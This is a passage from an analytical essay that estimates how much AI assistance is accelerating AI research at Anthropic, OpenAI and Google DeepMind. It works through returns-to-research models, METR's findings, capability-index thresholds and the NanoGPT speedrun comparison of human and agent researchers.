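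Even complete data would be hard to interpret, because dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input gives r only when growth is steady, and AI can make research input jump. Suppose that r stays at 1, that λ and β are both 0.5, and that input and efficiency each grow at a continuous rate of 1 a year. AI then multiplies research input by ten overnight. Over the next year, efficiency grows by 2.2 in log terms. An analyst who starts counting just after the jump divides 2.2 by 1 and estimates r at 2.2, while one who includes the jump divides by 3.3 and estimates it at 0.7.

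### Faster progress at Anthropic

Broader measures of capability did not start improving faster when OpenAI's loss did. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in trend in early 2026 in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that this ability can improve while loss hardly changes.

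Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a related reason in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that pretraining loss leaves out everything models learn afterward from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Kaplan also published Anthropic's loss curve, which appears to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This fits the idea that much of OpenAI's acceleration was specific to OpenAI.

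Anthropic's overall progress has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimates a doubling, with an interval of about 1.3-fold to threefold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much effective research labor must have grown to produce that doubling. Training compute also contributes to progress, so software progress has to run two to three times as fast to double the total. If labor and compute for experiments matter equally, effective labor has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Research problems also became harder during the faster year, so Cotra guesses that the uplift to effective labor is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

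The match is encouraging, but Cotra's squaring step assumes that the exponent on labor is 0.5, and the value of that exponent matters here. If we instead take the twelvefold report at face value and solve for the exponent, software progress two to three times as fast implies a λ of 0.28 to 0.44, before any allowance for harder problems. That is close to the 0.3 that Davidson and Houlden guessed for labor when compute is limited. If the true uplift is only fourfold, the range is 0.50 to 0.79. Even a twelvefold increase in research labor covers only about three and a half of the ten doublings in a thousandfold increase.

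The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also disputed. METR attributed most of it to AI assistance, but the public version of its report omits the reasons. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic could have made the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI made a year earlier. In the public scores, the slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and the slope of Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. It found that acceleration in three of four capability measures, and the exception was a test that gives models few attempts and no outside tools.

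If nostalgebraist is right, the λ calculated above is meaningless, because the calculation attributes to AI labor progress that came from a new training method. The redacted evidence might settle this, but for now outsiders can only trust METR's investigators or rely on a few noisy public scores.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment.

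In an interview published by The News International on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two statements could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Under Jones's law, steady progress requires ever more research input, and AI may have supplied growth in input that would otherwise have had to come from hiring. In that case AI would be a major contributor to progress that was no faster than before. The interview remark may also have been looser than the written report. Neither statement gives the size of AI's contribution.

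### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each gain in capability would have to help research for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They measure capability in ECI points. GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. In past data, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, so one point is worth about 15% more effective compute. (The percentages per point here are continuous rates.)

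They also assume that r is 1, because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. With an r of 1, a 15% efficiency gain leads to another of the same size only if it raises research input by 15%. One more ECI point would therefore have to make research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual effect is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. If staff now get four times as much done, the gain per point is log(4)/16, or 0.087. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

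Spread over the same 16 points, the newer twelvefold report changes the result to 15.5% per point, right at the threshold. But the staff were describing later, internal models, which presumably score higher, so the gain should be spread over more points. Over 25 points, for example, it is 10% per point. If labor is also only half of research input, as in Cotra's calculation, twelve times the labor is about 3.5 times the input, and the figure falls to 5% per point.

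Acceleration depends on how much the next point adds, so averages since 2025 may be the wrong measure. The reported uplift tripled between April and November, which is more than 15% per point if Anthropic's models gained fewer than about seven points in that time. In Epoch AI's scores, the best models gained almost nine points in the seven months from August 2025 to March 2026. At that pace, the recent figure would be about 13%, or lower if Anthropic's models improved faster. Two informal surveys cannot support a firm conclusion, but they are consistent with the authors' view that the effect per point has been rising.

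The threshold is no more certain. It equals 1/(6.5r), so at Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models it falls to 8%, which the original 9% estimate already exceeds. At 0.63, their value after adjusting for fixed compute, it rises to 24%. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose. They say the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

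The calibration also describes only the present. At 9% per point, AI would make research a thousand times as productive after about 80 points, which is five times the range the estimate is based on. At 15% per point, it would take 45 points.

### What people and agents achieve for the same money

The NanoGPT speedrun provides evidence that doesn't depend on surveys, because people and agents work on one task with a measurable result. It has some relevance to larger models, since Muon, an optimizer invented for the contest, was used to train the frontier-scale models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. According to METR, agents had received credit for four recent contributions to the speedrun by April 2026.

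METR's July study compares people and AI agents by their "expenditure horizon", the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The study estimates that human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, so $10,000 buys about 4%. The best agents achieved much less with similar budgets, and METR found that their horizons were at most about $3,000. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, and their apparent improvements disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurements.

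Agents' gains thus diminish faster than people's on this task. If they didn't, the two curves would no longer cross and the expenditure horizon would be undefined. METR suggests that if this happened across all frontier AI research, it would count as automation by many definitions. Later models have moved in that direction on a related task, where Fable 5 closed about twice as much of the performance gap as Opus 4.8.

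The study may understate what agents can do, because its setup was probably inefficient, with experiments making up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. It also did not test people working with agents, which may be better than either alone. But the study may overstate agents' abilities in other ways, since the models may have seen relevant ideas in training, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 70% of the best models' changes.

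In the human results, each 1% gain in training speed costs the same, so doubling the speed takes about 69 such steps and costs around $170,000 from any starting point. In Jones's law that corresponds to a β of zero and an infinite r. METR expected costs to rise and was surprised that they stayed constant. Contestants' tools may have improved as the problems got harder, or one doubling may be too short a stretch to show the rise. Either way, we can't get a believable r from this record, even though it is unusually clean.

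### Faster researchers or more of them

METR's study varies how much an agent spends, and Anthropic's figures describe people who work with AI. Neither varies the number of agents working on one problem at the same time, so neither measures the parallel-effort exponent for agents.

Naam argued against agent swarms in October on the grounds that returns diminish at each step from agents' activity to better AI. METR's results on single agents give this some support. If an agent beats a person at a budget of $1,000, running it twice should be better still, but the second run may mostly find what the first one found, as the apple-picking model predicts.

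Cotra would reply that AI has made Anthropic's researchers faster, which is different from giving it many more of them. A tenfold uplift means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. Cotra would therefore agree with Naam that extra researchers add little, but reject the conclusion that AI adds little. On this view, even if METR has interpreted Anthropic's experience correctly, it is evidence about the effect of faster researchers and much weaker evidence about the effect of having a thousand times as many.

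According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. But the company's stock of chips was not fixed during the period, and the speedrun suggests how much a fixed stock could matter. At the study's costs, a thousand agents with $10,000 each would use $7 million to $9 million worth of experiments, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips could not expand its experiments along with the number of agents.
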